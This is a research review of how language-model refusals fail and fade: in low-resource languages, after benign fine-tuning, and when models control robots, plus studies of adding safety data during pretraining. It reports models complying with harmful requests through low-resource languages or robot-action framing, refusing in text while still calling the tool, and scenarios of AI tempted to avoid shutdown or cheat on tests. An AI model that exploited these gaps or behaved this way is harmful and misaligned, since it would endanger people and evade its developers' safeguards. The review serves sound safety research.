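Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each made up more than 1 percent of it, and seven medium-resource languages each made up between 0.1 and 1 percent. The six low-resource languages, each below 0.1 percent, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, and GPT-4o-mini judged which replies were refusals.

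On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in medium-resource ones and 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. From high- to low-resource languages, the rate fell from 94.5 to 70.3 percent for Gemma, from 83.5 to 32.5 percent for Llama and from 85.6 to 28.8 percent for Qwen. The models refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so on average they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen barely did so in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5 percent of harmful requests and 39.8 percent of harmless ones. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 92.5 percent of 600 replies and erred mostly by counting too many refusals, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

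The researchers then looked for signs of harm recognition inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity over harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction v. The harmfulness score of a prompt x is

s(x) = h(x) · v

where h(x) is the activity at one middle layer after the model has read the prompt. When they removed this direction from the activity, refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15 percent in the other two models. Refusing therefore depends on this direction or on something closely tied to it.

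The same direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. But the harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Adding the direction brought back many refusals, though it had to be added more strongly in the low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm but fail to refuse.

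Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject matter, so a direction could separate them partly by topic. The researchers built a method that adds the direction whenever a simple classifier flags a prompt as harmful, and they tuned the classifier on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. Without any change to the models' parameters, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. The classifier had flagged about two thirds of the harmful requests that Qwen still didn't refuse, so low scores don't explain every failure to refuse. For Gemma that share was only 6 percent, so most of its remaining failures were harmful requests the classifier had missed.

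Refusal in these languages was weak from the start. If a low harmfulness score goes with a small margin, the refusals that do occur may also be easy to lose, but Aziz and colleagues didn't test this by fine-tuning the models. They also couldn't establish that the languages were rare in safety training, because a language's share of the web is a poor guide to its share of a developer's refusal examples. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that a model with little pretraining data in a language might not understand a request, whereas one with little safety training in it might understand the request but fail to refuse.

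### Refusals learned in other languages

Models can learn to refuse in a language without any refusal examples in that language. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed most refusals from two models, then retrained them on refusal data in different mixtures of 12 languages. The table gives average attack success rates in the lower-resource languages.

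| Refusal training | Examples | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages equally | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

English examples alone removed most harmful answers in both models. Adding examples in lower-resource languages helped only the second model further, though the larger mixtures also contained more examples. The original models had already refused most harmful requests in these languages, so the English examples may have restored an old behavior instead of teaching a new one. That would fit earlier evidence that lost refusals are often hidden rather than erased.

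Other results suggest that transfer between languages has limits. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) concludes that safety training in high-resource languages doesn't carry over reliably unless the data include some examples from other languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to an earlier test of whether a refusal direction found in one language controls refusals in another. In Qwen2.5-14B, directions from languages with good or partial safety alignment transferred broadly. Directions from the most poorly aligned languages had no reliable effect in any language, including other poorly aligned ones.

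The number of refusal examples in a language is therefore a poor measure of how rare the context is for the model. A model can apply refusals learned in English to a language with no refusal examples if it processes the two languages similarly. In Feldman's terms, a rule learned elsewhere covers the case, so the model has nothing to memorize.

### Fine-tuning in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether refusals in less common languages also disappear faster, reported in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generate 1,000 harmless English instructions with answers and translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then used LoRA to fine-tune six small chat models, with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, on one language at a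 time. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, both in English and in the language of the fine-tuning data, and measured how often it complied.

The researchers ranked the languages by how much online data exists in each and correlated this ranking with the ratio of compliance after fine-tuning to compliance before. If models lost refusals faster in less common languages, the correlations would be negative. When each model was tested in the language of its fine-tuning data, the correlations were positive for all six models, ranging from 0.23 to 0.84. They were statistically significant for two of the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B (0.84) and Gemma-3-1B (0.70). In those two models, compliance rose more in the languages with more data.

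This is evidence against the claim, but it is not strong. Each correlation is based on nine languages. The ratio is also the measure that made the common context look worse in the invented example. The figures may not even be ratios, since the caption of the paper's table mentions only compliance. If they are compliance rates after fine-tuning, they don't measure loss.

The models' language ability also makes these results hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, the models usually complied less often in other languages than in English, the reverse of what Aziz and colleagues found in larger models. Gemma-3-1B, for instance, complied with 30.2 percent of the English requests but only 17.7 percent of the Portuguese ones. A small model may write Portuguese or Irish too poorly to give an answer that counts as compliance. Compliance can therefore rise because fine-tuning improves the model's writing,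 or fall because bad training data damage it, even if the model is no more or less inclined to refuse. Reviewers found that 17 percent of the Irish translations they checked were inaccurate, compared with at most 2 percent in any other language.

Differences between languages with similar amounts of data were also large. Portuguese and Hindi have the same rank, but fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B in Portuguese raised its compliance with Portuguese requests from 13.2 to 25.8 percent, while fine-tuning it in Hindi lowered its compliance with Hindi requests from 23.0 to 13.7 percent. With gentler fine-tuning settings, final compliance was almost the same, at 25.9 percent in Portuguese and 25.3 percent in Hindi.

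Fine-tuning in another language also weakened refusals in a common one. Gemma-3-1B's compliance with English requests rose to 65.5 percent after fine-tuning in English and to 76.8 percent after fine-tuning in Hindi. Each model's local test used the same language as its fine-tuning data, so the experiment varied the old refusals and the new data together. It would be cleaner to fine-tune a model on a single dataset, test it in every language, and count only the requests it had refused before fine-tuning.

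### From chat to robot control

Refusal rates differ more between chat and action than between most languages. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave five dangerous tasks to seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One task was an attack on a doll, and the other four involved hazards such as heat, electricity or household chemicals. They ran each task ten times per model in the text versions, and five times per model with each method of controlling a simulated two-armed robot.

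| What the model had to do | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Give a user instructions in text | 73% |
| Write a plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write code that moves the robot | 25% |
| Look at camera images and position the robot's grippers | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects present | 18% |
| Look at camera images and set the robot's joint angles | 19% |

Six of the models then controlled a physical robot and refused in 18 percent of the 612 trials in which they positioned the grippers. Three of them also refused in 41 percent of another 252 trials, in which they set the joint angles, compared with 31 percent in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol had refused 76 percent, but neither refused in any of their 201 trials on the physical robot.

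The models refused most often when they were told about the robot but only had to write a plan. The robot setting alone therefore didn't weaken refusals, which dropped when the models had to act. The rarity may lie in the kind of response as much as in the context. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moving from conversation to action through software tools lowered refusal rates in all eight models tested, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Instructions that merely described the model as an agent had no consistent effect.

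*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) finds that models may refuse a request in words and still call the tool that would carry it out. A test that checks only the text would count this as a refusal even though the model called the tool.

Some of the failures on the robot had causes other than safety training. In recordings from the physical robot, Sun and colleagues found that the most common failure was misidentifying an object and so missing the hazard. In other trials, a model named the object correctly but didn't work out the danger. In the 174 runs where a model went along with heating a pressurized can, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited those dangers in text.

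However, missing information can't fully explain the difference between text and simulation. For three of the tasks, the researchers gave the models the same list of objects in both settings. The models refused 172 of 210 requests for a plan but none of the requests to act. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to attack the doll in every text version but attempted the attack in every simulated trial with the same list. The exact percentages are less certain, because each task had only one wording and a language model judged the simulated trials.

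Sun and colleagues describe the gap as a failure to generalize from text to action. That is the most likely explanation, since safety training and testing happen mostly in chat and virtual environments, but the developers haven't published how many refusals in robot control their data contain. The researchers tested finished models and didn't train them further, so the experiment doesn't show that refusals in robot control are lost sooner. Some may also have existed at an earlier checkpoint and disappeared during later training on agent tasks, but only tests of earlier checkpoints could confirm this or rule it out.

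### Training order and demographic groups

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, measured what a model lost between two stages of training, so their results do concern forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with only pretraining, on a safety task and a question-answering task, in both orders. For whichever task came first, they calculated

forgetting = accuracy after the first task − accuracy after both tasks

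The safety tasks were ToxiGenQA (labelling statements about demographic groups as toxic or not), BBQ (answering questions without relying on stereotypes) and SaFeRDialogues (responding well to criticism of an unsafe remark). The question-answering tasks were ARC (school science), CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2. None of these six tasks tests refusals. The table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

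| Pair of tasks | Safety lost when trained first | Question answering lost when trained first |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA and ARC | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2 | 38.1 | 9.3 |
| BBQ and ARC | 43.5 | 1.0 |
| BBQ and CommonsenseQA | 46.9 | 16.9 |
| BBQ and CommonsenseQA 2 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues and ARC | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues and CommonsenseQA | 0.8 | 0.0 |
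| SaFeRDialogues and CommonsenseQA 2 | 4.4 | −1.0 |

In all nine pairs, the model's performance fell more on the safety task than on the question-answering task, with average drops of 17.9 and 3.8 points. The researchers kept the number of training examples roughly equal for most tasks, so a shortage of safety examples doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the difference may come from how far each score could fall. CommonsenseQA 2 has yes-or-no questions, so guessing gives 50 percent. The model scored about 61 percent on it before training on ToxiGenQA and 52 percent afterwards, so the loss of 9.3 points removed most of its margin above chance. Its ToxiGenQA score started above 90 percent and had far more room to fall. As in Guo and colleagues' comparison, the model had probably also learned much of the science and common sense in pretraining.

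The amount lost also depended heavily on the second task. Training on CommonsenseQA 2 nearly erased ToxiGenQA but did relatively little damage to BBQ, while the other two question sets had the opposite effect. Ung and colleagues suggest that similar formats matter. ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2 both offer two choices, so the new answers may have interfered directly with the old ones.

To see whether the loss fell unequally on demographic groups, the researchers defined

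biased forgetting for a group = forgetting for that group − forgetting over all groups

Each group's loss is measured from its own earlier accuracy, so the metric doesn't count weak initial learning as forgetting. The metric was highest, at 10.09 points, for ToxiGenQA followed by CommonsenseQA 2. In that case, the model lost 38 points of accuracy on average and about 48 on statements about Muslims, the worst affected of 13 groups. Accuracy on that group also fell the most after the other two question sets.

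Some of this gap is probably chance, since the worst of 13 groups is likely to be one that was also unlucky. If the groups are about equal in size, each has roughly 340 test statements, and chance alone could put the worst group around five points above the average. But the order of the groups was fairly consistent across the later tasks, with rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.46 between ARC and the other two question sets, which chance wouldn't produce.

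Ung and colleagues sampled the same number of examples from every group, so rarity in the safety data can't be the cause. Some groups may have been rarer in pretraining, or statements about them may have been harder to judge, but the researchers measured neither. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of finished models, also finds unequal protection of demographic groups. It suggests that safety datasets contain too few examples of less visible kinds of abuse, such as language aimed at disabled people, but it doesn't test this explanation or follow the models through further training.

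### Loss by topic

Refusals also weaken unevenly across topics. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat models on harmless reasoning problems or doctor-patient conversations, then tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. Llama-3-8B's share of harmful answers rose from 1.2 percent to 12.4 percent after the reasoning data and to 38.9 percent after the medical data. Qwen2.5-7B's share rose from 9.1 percent to 17.9 percent after the reasoning data and to 12.4 percent after the medical data.

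Llama became less safe in every category after fine-tuning. Harmful answers increased most for malware, fraud and political campaigning, and fraud and political campaigning were also among Qwen's weakest categories. Before fine-tuning, Llama had given harmful answers only for malware, political campaigning and privacy violations. Two of these three categories were among those that deteriorated most, which fits the idea that small margins disappear first. Fraud doesn't fit, because Llama had refused every fraud request at the start.

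The initial weakness was also slight, at about four harmful answers to 330 requests (1.2 percent). With 30 requests per category, each harmful answer changes a category's rate by more than three points. Farn and colleagues didn't know how many examples of each category the developers had used in safety training, so they couldn't tell whether the losses were related to rarity. Another possible explanation is that requests for campaign messages or deceptive letters resemble ordinary writing tasks, so training on answered requests would interfere more with those refusals.

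Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, come closer to linking loss with rarity. They gave a model safety training on 2,000 examples, fine-tuned it on other tasks, and recorded which of the safety examples it began to answer harmfully. Harmful examples made up 0, 10 or 20 percent of the fine-tuning data. The model forgot about twice as many safety examples at 10 or 20 percent as at 0. It forgot many of the same examples regardless of the percentage, and the overlap was also substantial when the researchers changed the task.

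Chen and colleagues say the vulnerable examples are often underrepresented in the safety data. Their evidence is that the vulnerable group was much smaller than the other one. But they formed the groups by which examples the model later forgot, so the vulnerable group would be smaller whenever the model forgot fewer than half of the examples, whether or not its topics were rare. To show that the topics were rare, the researchers would have to count how many similar examples each forgotten one had in the training data.

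The vulnerable examples were also more sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters, even though the model had learned them. This supports the view that some refusals are fragile from the moment safety training ends. The fragility could come from rarity, similarity to harmless requests, or something else that makes an example hard to learn.

No study appears to vary how many refusal examples a model receives on one topic and then measure how long those refusals last, but the design in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) could be extended to do this. The paper describes training on 500 harassment prompts and testing on chemical and biological requests. Two other language models screened 700 candidate prompts and found two that touched on the test topic, which the researchers removed. Any refusals on that topic after this training therefore can't come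 from memorized examples of it. Researchers could repeat the training with 5, 50 or 500 examples from the test topic, keeping the total constant, and measure how much refusal each amount adds. They could then fine-tune all the versions on the same harmless data and follow only the requests that each version had refused.

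## Showing safety data earlier in training

Developers usually teach refusals in post-training, after the model has learned most of what it knows. They could instead move some refusal examples into pretraining, which requires no new data and might make refusals last longer. The best evidence for showing data earlier comes from experiments with music, chemistry and general instructions, while results with safety data are less consistent.

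### Moving post-training data into pretraining

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* tracks what a model has learned through three stages of training. The researchers pretrained language models on web text, post-trained them on a smaller target dataset, and then fine-tuned them on different data. In some runs, they also mixed a share λ of the target data into pretraining. The model sees the target data only in post-training when λ is 0, and also sees all of it once during pretraining when λ is 1. Most models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The researchers repeated part of the work with 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on about 20 billion tokens.

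The target data were either MusicPile, a collection of texts about music, or FLAN, a set of instructions with answers. For the last stage, the researchers used 200 million tokens of either chemistry texts or the other of these two datasets. None of the experiments measured refusals.

In the first experiment, post-training on music continued until the loss on new music texts stopped falling. By then, the models had nearly the same loss whatever the value of λ. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with more music in pretraining had lower losses on music. A developer who tested the models after post-training but not after fine-tuning would have missed this difference.

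The study plots these losses but doesn't give their values. An earlier version, *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), shows the music losses on a scale from about 1.4 to 2.2. At a loss of 1.4, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 4, and at 2.2 about 1 in 9.

The models with early exposure had also trained on more music in total, which could explain why they retained more. In a second experiment, every model therefore trained on the music data exactly once, with a share λ in pretraining and the rest in post-training. The datasets had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, about 0.3 to 3 percent of the pretraining text. Models with a larger λ had higher loss on music before the chemistry fine-tuning, because they had less post-training on it, but lower loss afterwards.

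The researchers conclude that the best division of the data lies between the two extremes. This makes sense for a developer who wants good performance both before and after fine-tuning. But they also report that retained performance improved consistently as λ rose, so for retention alone, the best choice would be to put all the music in pretraining and skip post-training.

Both experiments used one fixed set of training settings. When the researchers varied settings such as the learning rate and batch size, early exposure still improved the trade-off between keeping the old material and learning the new. This held for all four combinations of target and later data in models with 135 million parameters.

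The results with 1 billion parameters were less uniform. Early exposure improved retention when the target was music or Tülu 3, but not noticeably when it was FLAN. Tülu 3 is a mixture that includes safety examples alongside chat, mathematics and code. The researchers measured the average loss on the whole mixture, so the Tülu 3 result doesn't show that refusals lasted longer.

They looked for the same effect in OLMo-2-7B, where chemistry fine-tuning had raised the loss most on unfamiliar examples. The assistant version might have predicted those examples less well to begin with, so they compared examples that it predicted equally well. The loss still rose about four times as much on unfamiliar examples as on familiar ones. But familiarity is only a rough substitute for early exposure, because an example can also be familiar to a model if its text is easy or resembles other text.

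### Why early examples might last longer

The researchers explain their results with a simplified network of two layers, in which the output is the input multiplied by two matrices. Each feature of the data has a strength in the network, which is the product of two parameters, a and b, one from each layer. If the correct strength is s, a training step changes the parameters by approximately

change in a = −ηv(ab − s)b

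change in b = −ηv(ab − s)a

where η is the learning rate and v measures how much the feature varies in the training inputs.

Suppose some features matter only for music. In ordinary web text v is zero for these features, so pretraining leaves a and b close to zero. If they are exactly zero when post-training begins, both changes are also zero, and the network can't learn the features no matter how much music it trains on. It can lower its loss on music only by adjusting features it also uses for other text. Fine-tuning on chemistry then changes those shared features and undoes the improvement.

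If pretraining includes some music, the network learns the music features then and can strengthen them in post-training. Chemistry texts don't use these features, so v is zero again during fine-tuning and the features don't change. A small amount of music can be enough. If a music feature has strength β in the music data and music makes up a share α of pretraining, the feature's effective strength is αβ. This only has to be large enough for the network to learn the feature before pretraining ends.

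The explanation is plausible, but the formal proof has a flaw. It assumes that post-training changes the strength of each conflicting shared feature by more than 2β. It also assumes that, for some α, the music features are stronger than the shared ones in the mixed data:

αβ > (1 − α)σ₁ + ασ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the strengths of a shared feature in web text and in music. Since σ₂ is greater than σ₁ + 2β, the right side is always at least 2αβ, so the inequality can't hold. The theorem also compares only how much the loss rises during fine-tuning, and a model whose loss doesn't rise can still end up worse if it started worse. Feng describes the theory as an illustration of a mechanism, not a proof about modern language models.

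The explanation would apply to refusals only if the later data don't change the relevant features. Feng notes that the experiments used clearly different kinds of data and didn't test later data that were closely related to the target or conflicted with it. Ordinary helpful answers may conflict with refusals in this way.

### Dropout and replay

The researchers also tried adding dropout and replay to post-training. Dropout switches off a few randomly chosen internal values of the network at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Replay here meant adding a small amount of general web text to the target data.

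In models with 135 million parameters, dropout and replay both improved retention of the target data, with or without early exposure. In models with 1 billion parameters, dropout still helped, but replay hardly affected retention of the target data, though it did help preserve general abilities. Combining early exposure, dropout and replay gave the best retention of the target data, although dropout often made these larger models worse at predicting general web text.

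### Safety data at different points in pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens to test the effect of introducing safety data at different times. To make the safety data, they had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to explain the danger, and they turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. In some runs they also scattered a special tag through harmful text to mark it as potentially unsafe.

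The models began training on the safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. Before that, they trained only on safe text. All of them then went through the same post-training, which included refusals, followed by one pass through the math problems in GSM8K.

The researchers generated answers with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam drafts ten continuations at once and discards the half most likely to be followed by the unsafe tag. The table shows which starting point gave the safest answers.

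| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
| After post-training | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20 percent | 0 percent |
| Requests with an added text optimized to defeat refusals | Little difference | 20 or 60 percent |

Sam and colleagues conclude that earlier safety data generally make models more robust, but starting at the very beginning of pretraining (0 percent) was best only with SafeBeam, and even then not against the optimized attacks. Some safety data in pretraining seem better than none, because with ordinary sampling, the models that never received any were the least safe after pretraining. The results don't show that the data need to be there from the first token.

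SafeBeam works better when tagging starts early because it depends on how well the model predicts the unsafe tag, and a model that has trained with the tag for longer should predict it better. The models with tags from the start also had the clearest internal separation between safe and harmful text, but they weren't the safest with ordinary sampling.

Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data. The model trained on the mixture with safety data for 600 billion tokens in the earliest schedule, 480 billion in the one starting at 20 percent, and 240 billion in the latest. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't hold the amount fixed. The extra data might explain why the earliest schedule did well with SafeBeam, but it can't explain why starting at 20 percent did better with ordinary sampling, because that model had less safety data.

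The researchers suggest that models benefit from learning general material from safe text first. The result could also be due to chance. Each schedule seems to have had only one pretraining run, and the error ranges for ordinary sampling come from generating answers repeatedly with the same models, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. A later start also delayed the model's first exposure to harmful subjects, so the experiment didn't vary the timing of refusals alone.

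### Documents about well-behaved AI

Safety data don't have to contain refusals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of articles, stories and other documents in which an AI system is tempted, for example, to avoid shutdown, but chooses the aligned action, the one its developers would want. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage of pretraining called midtraining. The generated documents made up about 1 percent of the tokens in each stage.

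The researchers then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. On questions related to the documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had trained on the documents. On questions from a textbook that the researchers had not used to write documents, the rates were 40 and 6 percent.

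The difference remained after post-training on about 2 million conversations. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other model. But the conversations included about 150,000 safety examples, so this was a less demanding test than fine-tuning that weakens safety behavior.

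Tice and colleagues also found that most of the benefit remained if they added the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of pretraining. This is further evidence against a simple rule that earlier is better. It is also useful to developers, who can add midtraining to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the late version on a model about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, and left a third unchanged. They then post-trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

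On the multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. The model trained on documents about aligned AI and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and each did better on one of the other two. Both scored at least as well as the third model on all seven. Training on documents about misaligned AI therefore didn't make the model behave worse in chat, and sometimes helped. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may have made alignment more prominent for the model. The three models had similar average scores on tests where they acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating.

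Reasoning training may have overwritten what the documents taught, or the model may never have applied the lesson beyond scenarios like those in the documents. OpenAI reports signs of both, since the effects of the misaligned documents tended to fade during post-training and both kinds of documents had inconsistent effects in unfamiliar settings. The test also used about a sixteenth as many document tokens as the full version of the earlier test by Tice and colleagues. OpenAI's researchers say that more data, other kinds of documents or an earlier start might work better.

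### Uneven schedules

Timing can also affect whether a network uses the same internal parts for two behaviors. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Four solved examples in each input showed which rule to follow. A balanced schedule split the inputs evenly between the two rules throughout training. An uneven schedule started with 90 percent copy-last inputs and gradually lowered that share to 50 percent.

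All 100 networks on the uneven schedule learned both rules, compared with 22 of 100 on the balanced schedule. The researchers then trained the networks that had learned both to refuse one task while continuing to do the other. Networks from the balanced schedule often refused the wrong task early in this fine-tuning, while those from the uneven schedule rarely did.

To find out why, the researchers disabled part of each network's second layer, the attention block that combines information from different positions in the input. In networks from the uneven schedule, accuracy fell to 2 percent on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99 percent on copying the last. In networks from the balanced schedule, it fell to 52 percent on the first symbol and 43 percent on the last. The balanced networks used the same part for both tasks, so training them to refuse one also affected the other.

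The schedule doesn't have to change over time. The researchers also trained networks on a constant mixture of 15 percent of one task and 85 percent of the other. These networks learned both tasks, though more slowly, and once again, fine-tuning them to refuse one task had little effect on the other. Rarity may have been protective in this experiment, which is the opposite of what the claim about rare refusals predicts. If a network learns a rare behavior later than a common one, the two may end up in different parts of the network, where later training on one disturbs the other less.

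The tasks and networks were very simple. Across all the settings the researchers tried, the correlation between how specialized a network's parts were and how often it refused the wrong task weakened from −0.70 with two layers to −0.21 with four. Requests to a chatbot also have far more in common with one another than these two tasks need to.

In the copying experiment, the uneven schedule also contained fewer examples of one task in total. A second experiment kept the totals equal. It used a made-up language of short descriptions of people, with rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder". In every main schedule, 40 percent of the pretraining sentences overall broke a rule. One schedule kept the share at 40 percent throughout, while another raised it from 5 to 80 percent. All the networks then trained only on sentences that followed the rules.

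After this training, networks from both schedules almost never broke the rules when writing freely. When given unfinished sentences that directly tested a rule, the networks that had started with mostly correct sentences broke the rules less often than those trained on a constant mixture. They did about as well as networks pretrained with only 5 percent rule-breaking sentences throughout. Networks with the reverse schedule, from 80 to 5 percent, did as badly as networks with 80 percent throughout.

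This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that order matters when the data are the same. The early examples still had an effect after a long period of training in which most sentences broke the rules. However, the training on correct sentences stands in for post-training, and the researchers didn't follow it with unrelated fine-tuning. The experiment shows that early examples can make a behavior easier to teach fully, but it didn't test whether the behavior then lasts longer.

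### Timing, repetition or variety

Repetition can't explain the results of the second music experiment, because every model was trained on the same texts once. Timing is the obvious alternative, but mixing the data with general text might also protect what the model learns. Moving data into pretraining changes both the timing and the mixing, because post-training presents the data alone.

The evidence on mixing is divided. Replay, which also mixes general text with the target data, hardly improved retention in the larger models, which suggests that mixing isn't enough. But the general text made up only 1 or 10 percent of the post-training data, far less than in pretraining. Tice and colleagues' midtraining result suggests that late data can work well if it is surrounded by general text. A direct test would mix the same music texts into either the first or the last tenth of pretraining.

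Variety may matter more for safety data, because refusals have to work in many contexts. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a short safety verdict every few hundred tokens into ordinary pretraining text, so that the model practiced judging safety on almost every subject. They also added such verdicts to the post-training answers. The model stops answering if it produces an "unsafe" verdict.

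They first tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where a request was harmful if it asked which drug would cause a particular injury. They pretrained two models on data with no direct answers to such requests, and included the verdicts in only one model's data. After harmless fine-tuning, the model without verdicts answered 43.2 percent of harmful requests, compared with 2.2 percent for the model with them. The verdicts also made 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on real web text safer after both harmless and harmful fine-tuning.

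The ordinary model in that comparison had no verdicts in post-training either, so the result doesn't show how much early placement contributed. Li and colleagues argue that verdicts on varied pretraining text teach the model to recognize a wider range of safe and unsafe material. But a verdict every few hundred tokens in 100 billion tokens of text comes to hundreds of millions of verdicts, so the verdicts were numerous as well as varied and early.

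Timing matters in small networks and for music texts, where researchers held the amount of data fixed. For safety data, nobody has separated the effect of timing from the effects of amount and variety. The results of Sam and colleagues and Tice and colleagues suggest that including safety data in pretraining at all matters more than including it from the beginning.

Early exposure may also work less well for rare refusals than for music. Even the smallest music dataset amounted to 0.3 percent of the pretraining text. If a developer spreads 50 refusals for some unusual context evenly through a trillion tokens, they will be 20 billion tokens apart, and the model may forget much of each one before it reaches the next. Putting them together near the end of pretraining would avoid those gaps but give up most of the head start.

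## Choosing which safety examples to add and repeat

Developers can include only a limited number of safety examples, because good ones are expensive to write and too many examples of refusals make a model decline harmless requests. To make refusals last in unusual contexts, a developer could repeat the few examples from those contexts, write more varied ones, save some for later training, or use examples that explain the reasons behind a behavior.

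### What ten times as many examples would buy

In the toy model, showing a rare behavior in 1 percent of the data instead of 0.1 percent makes it last 454 steps of later training instead of 184. Once the margin is large, each further tenfold increase in frequency adds only about 230 steps, because margins grow roughly logarithmically.

For the same reason, removing some examples of a common behavior has little effect on how long it lasts. Suppose the extra examples of the rare behavior replace some from a behavior that makes up 10 percent of the data. The common behavior's share falls to 9.1 percent and it lasts 680 steps instead of 690, while the rare behavior lasts 270 steps longer.

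This trade becomes less attractive as the number of rare behaviors grows. The table compares the original shares (10 percent for the common behavior and 0.1 percent for each rare one) with an equal split of the same total.

| Number of rare behaviors | Division of the data | Steps until the common behavior is lost | Steps until each rare behavior is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Original | 690 | 184 |
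| 10 | Equal | 454 | 454 |
| 100 | Original | 690 | 184 |
| 100 | Equal | 272 | 272 |

With 100 rare behaviors, the common one loses more than half of its durability and each rare one gains only 88 steps.

The actual benefit may be even smaller. Maini and colleagues found that the size of a class hardly affected how long a network remembered the images in it. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, adding about 40 times as many refusals made only a modest difference.

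A developer can make a behavior more frequent in the training data by repeating existing examples or by writing new ones. Repetition takes less work, and giving an example ten times the weight in the loss has nearly the same effect as ten copies. But copies mainly raise the margin on one prompt, and other prompts benefit only if the network represents them similarly. Copies also repeat the refusal's wording, which may make refusals easier to lose. In Chang and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, repeated text had an early advantage over paraphrases, but it didn't last. New examples are probably more useful for refusals, which have to work on prompts that the model hasn't trained on.

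### The Goldilocks method

Hacohen and Tuytelaars designed Goldilocks to choose which old images to replay while a network learns a new task. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on the first task and record each training image's learning speed, the share of epochs after which the network classifies it correctly.
2. Discard a chosen percentage of the fastest-learned images and a chosen percentage of the slowest.
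3. Fill the store with a random sample of the remaining images.
4. Replay the stored images during the next task.

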